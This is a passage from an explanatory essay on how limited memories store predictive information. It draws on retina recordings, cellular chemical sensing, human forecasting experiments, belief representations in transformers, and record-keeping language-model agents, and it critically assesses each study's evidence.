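Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive information in a sensory population*, made this comparison for ganglion cells, which send the eye's signals to the brain. They recorded 53 of these cells in a patch of salamander retina while a dark bar moved across its view. The bar had some inertia, but random kicks kept changing its course. In any sixtieth of a second, almost every cell either fired once or stayed silent, so the activity of five cells can be written as a five-digit binary word, which serves as the memory state.

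The bar's current position and velocity give all the information its past contains about its future, but a small memory can't store both accurately. Palmer and colleagues calculated that 0.42 bits about the past can provide 0.40 bits about the future if they mostly describe position, but only 0.18 if more of them describe velocity.

To find out what information the cells' activity carries about the future, the experimenters had to show the same future many times and check whether the cells' activity before it began was consistent. Replaying one film would have repeated the past as well, so they created 100 different pasts for each of 30 futures, with paths that merged at a set moment.

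One group of five cells held 0.11 bits about the past. A memory of that size can hold at most 0.097 bits about the future, and the group reached 0.98 ± 0.39 of this maximum. Each of the 53 cells belonged to at least one group that came close to the maximum for its memory size.

This evidence is weaker than it first seems. The error range includes a group that misses 40 per cent of the available predictive information. Each cell also belongs to 270,725 possible groups of five, and with so many groups and a noisy estimate for each, some are likely to land near the curve by luck. Palmer and colleagues acknowledge that not all groups came close, and argue that the groups that matter are those the brain reads together, but the recordings don't show which groups those are.

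The brain receives only the retina's output and never sees the bar, so Palmer and colleagues also measured how well the cells' activity predicted their own later activity in response to films of underwater scenes. Larger groups of cells carried about twice as much predictive information per spike as small ones, which means that much of this information lies in patterns across cells. With random checkerboards in place of the films, the predictability disappeared within a few frames, which suggests that it came from the scenes rather than the retina's own rhythms.

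### Chemical sensing in cells

A single cell also has to act on a summary of its past, which it has to build out of proteins. In *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction*, Tjalma, Galstyan and colleagues (2023) calculated how well it can do this. In their basic model, receptors on the cell bind a chemical and switch on readout molecules, which later switch off. The number of active readouts is the cell's memory of the chemical's concentration.

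If the concentration drifts so that only its present value helps predict its future, the memory on the bottleneck curve is a copy of the latest value. The cell can make this copy with readouts that switch off very quickly. But a receptor is either bound or unbound at any moment, so it gives only a noisy sample of the concentration. Readouts that stay on longer average many samples from the same receptors, so they extract more information per protein, although some of it is out of date.

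With a fixed number of proteins, the cell predicts best by averaging the signal over a period of time. The resulting memory lies below the bottleneck curve, but it holds more predictive information than any memory on the curve that the cell could build with the same proteins. This is because the curve counts all stored bits equally, while in a cell the bits about the most recent signal require the most protein. The result holds even if running the network takes no energy. If it does take energy, the power needed to copy the signal grows without limit as the copying gets faster.

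Maximising the information stored about the past is an even worse strategy. Tjalma and colleagues found that cells designed this way fell far below the curve, because they filled their memory with bits that took few resources but predicted little.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims through its surroundings, so the concentration it senses tends to keep rising or falling for a while, and the rate of change helps predict what comes next. An instantaneous measurement of that rate would be the most predictive per bit stored, but the signal would be too faint to distinguish from noise in the cell's chemistry. The best network compares concentrations over a longer interval, which gives a more reliable but less recent estimate of the rate. Tjalma and colleagues conclude that the bacterium's network is well suited to predicting concentration changes in shallow gradients.

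These results are calculations about a known network, and the study did not measure predictive information in living bacteria. They still change how we should interpret experiments like the one on the retina. A memory below the curve may be using its resources as well as possible, so its distance from the curve measures waste only if every bit takes the same resources to store.

### Human forecasts

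Researchers can't measure a person's memory state directly, but they can work out which forecasts a limited memory would produce. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2020) models a person who watches a number fluctuate around a fixed but unknown mean. At each step, the number keeps a fraction ρ (its persistence) of its distance from the mean and receives a random shock. The person knows ρ and sees the latest value exactly, but has only a noisy memory of earlier values. As in Fox and Tishby's model, this memory's capacity is a limit on mutual information.

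The best forecast for h steps ahead is

ρ^h × latest value + (1 − ρ^h) × estimated mean

With limited memory, the estimated mean never settles at the true one, as it would with unlimited memory. The best limited memory holds a single noisy number, a running average that gives recent values more weight even though every value is equally informative about the mean. New values therefore keep shifting the estimate, and forecasts overreact to news.

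Suppose ρ is 0, so each value is independent of the last, and the person's initial uncertainty about the mean has the same variance as the values. With one bit of memory per step, the latest value always gets a weight of one third in the estimated mean. A value 3 units above what the person remembers as average therefore raises the next forecast by 1 unit. Someone who knew the mean wouldn't change the forecast.

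In *Overreaction and Working Memory*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020) tested forecasts of this kind of process. In their main experiment, 207 participants saw 40 past values and then made forecasts for another 40 rounds. They measured how much the forecast of the next value rose for each one-unit rise in the latest value. For correct forecasts, this number equals the true persistence. The table combines these results with figures from their *Internet Appendix* to the published study. The last column gives the memory model's prediction if the latest value always had a weight of 0.45 in the estimated mean.

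| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Memory model with a weight of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 1 | about 1 | 1 |

People overreacted most when successive values were least correlated. In the memory model, this is because the forecast for a very persistent process hardly depends on the mean, so a poor estimate of the mean does little harm. In the full model, the weight varies with persistence. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues fitted the model's parameters only to the forecasts one step ahead, and it also matched the forecasts two, five and ten steps ahead.

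We can infer little from the match about how much people remember. A weight of 0.45 implies 0.3 bits of memory per step if they start out as uncertain about the mean as in the example above, and 2.3 bits if their initial variance is ten times as large. Both figures are implausibly small, which is also the problem with Wilson's account of human biases.

A more direct objection is that the participants didn't need to remember anything, because the past values were on the screen. Afrouzi and colleagues therefore propose a different model, in which the whole record is available but bringing it to mind takes effort. Their model weights all older values equally, whereas the memory model gives more weight to recent ones.

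When the true persistence was 0, a one-unit rise in the second-most-recent value raised forecasts by 0.03, with a standard error of 0.04. The memory model implies a rise of 0.08 in its 0.3-bit version and 0.24 in its 2.3-bit version. The data count against the 2.3-bit version but don't distinguish the 0.3-bit version from a model in which the older values all have the same slight effect.

Two other explanations don't involve memory, but each conflicts with the data. The first is that people believe the mean drifts, which would make old values less relevant. Everyone who saw the same values should then make the same forecasts, but forecasters differ. The second is *diagnostic expectations*, in which people exaggerate whatever the news implies about the future. When persistence is 0, the news implies nothing about the future, so this theory predicts no overreaction, but overreaction was largest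 in that case.

People might also overestimate persistence, the explanation Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025) favour in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*. They told students in Osaka the exact rule behind the numbers, including the persistence and the mean of 75, and kept the last 40 values on the screen. When the persistence was 0, the right forecast was always 75, yet when students raised their forecast of the current value by one unit, they raised their forecast of the next value by 0.64 on average.

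This measure compares two forecasts, so it would also pick up guesses that rose and fell together for some unrelated reason. Still, poor memory for the mean can't cause the bias when the mean is given, so at least some of the bias must have another source.

Overestimated persistence does not easily explain longer forecasts, however. Someone who mistook a persistence of 0.2 for 0.62 would expect only 0.62⁵, or 9 per cent, of today's deviation to survive five steps, so the overreaction should fade. But *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) reports that overreaction is stronger at longer horizons. Duffy and colleagues asked only about the current value and the next, so their experiment doesn't test this. No single explanation covers both sets of results. In both experiments, people made poor use of a past they could see, which points to a limit on processing more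 than on storage.

### Beliefs inside transformers

Researchers can inspect every number inside a neural network. For the 2024 paper *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from processes with hidden states. They had designed the processes, so they could calculate the correct belief about the hidden state after any history. They then looked for a linear map, meaning a fixed set of weighted sums, that turned the network's internal activity into those beliefs.

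For a process with three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside it. A map from the trained network's activity to beliefs recovered this pattern.

The network also kept more information than it needed to forecast the next symbol. In one process, every third symbol shows whether the two random symbols before it differ. The second symbol is a coin toss whether the first was 0 or 1, so both cases give the same forecast for the next symbol. They give different beliefs, though, because the first symbol helps determine the third. The trained network's activity distinguished beliefs of this kind, although the researchers had to combine several layers to see it.

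A 2025 follow-up, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how the network computes these beliefs. The usual method updates beliefs one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes the symbols in parallel. In the networks studied, the first layer computed a restricted version of the update that could be done in parallel, and later layers refined it.

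*Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026) studied transformers trained on sequences produced by several processes at once. A joint belief about ten independent two-state processes takes 1,023 numbers, while a separate belief about each takes ten in total. The trained transformers used separate beliefs when the processes were independent. Early in training, they tended to use separate beliefs even when the processes were related and this made their predictions worse.

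That uses few dimensions, but it doesn't show that the networks store few bits about the past. In the two-state world with direct sight, a network that holds only the current state stores 1 bit, while one that holds the last ten states stores 7.5 bits. Both have 0.278 bits about the future, and the same kind of linear map can read the correct belief from either. Finding the belief in a network therefore shows that it has the predictive information, but not how much else it has kept.

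Storing an exact belief may itself be wasteful, since in the noisy two-state world it encodes the entire past. Transformers also have little need to compress the past, because they can access every symbol in their window. To test the thesis on them, researchers would have to limit what passes from one step to the next and then measure both kinds of information, as has been done for the retina.

### Language-model agents that keep records

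Many agents built on language models save records of past tasks in an external store and consult them later. Such a store can grow almost without limit, but Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of these systems, *From Storage to Experience*, that unrestricted growth harms performance because errors spread. They cite two studies for this, one of which is *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

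Xiong and colleagues tested three agents: one answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent retrieved one to four records of similar tasks and used them as examples. Each agent began with 100 or 180 records, and the experimenters varied what it added. The table shows each agent's success rate, with the final number of records in brackets.

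| What the agent added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Every task | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Tasks a language model approved | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Tasks checked against the right answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Saving everything clearly hurt two of the agents, but for the third the difference was three of 1,200 test cases. The survey's warning is also too broad if it refers to size alone, since the agents with checked records did best with about a thousand of them.

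Errors explain the results better. When a retrieved record closely resembled the new task, the agents tended to copy its answer, right or wrong, and a copied mistake was then stored as another example. To test this, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same records with the correct paths in place of its own. It did better, and its lead over the agent that saved everything grew as the tasks went on. In another test, they put errors into the initial records, and performance fell within 500 tasks even though the store never grew.

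*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes another problem with large stores, where a record remains intact but becomes useless because newer ones outrank it in every search. But its curves of performance against store size are synthetic, so they don't show how serious this problem is.

An ideal agent would never do worse with more records, because it could ignore the extra ones. It would also recognise that its own unchecked plan for a drive contains no new evidence about the right plan, because the data processing inequality implies that a plan derived from what the agent already had can't add any. The real agents fell short in judging which records to trust, a limit on computation that more storage would not remove.

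Besides being carefully selected, the checked records had the advantage of outside information, because the check used the right answers, which the agent had no access to. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that current models far surpass. Better models may be harder to mislead with bad examples, though Xiong and colleagues saw the same tendency to copy in two stronger models of the time.

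The agents could manage with far fewer records when their results were reliably checked. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that the agents rarely retrieved or that had led to poor results. The hospital agent's store shrank from 1,012 records to 248, and its success rate rose from 38.9 to 42.9 per cent. When a language model judged the results instead, deleting records based on those judgments lowered the network agent's success rate from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, because it sometimes removed good examples.
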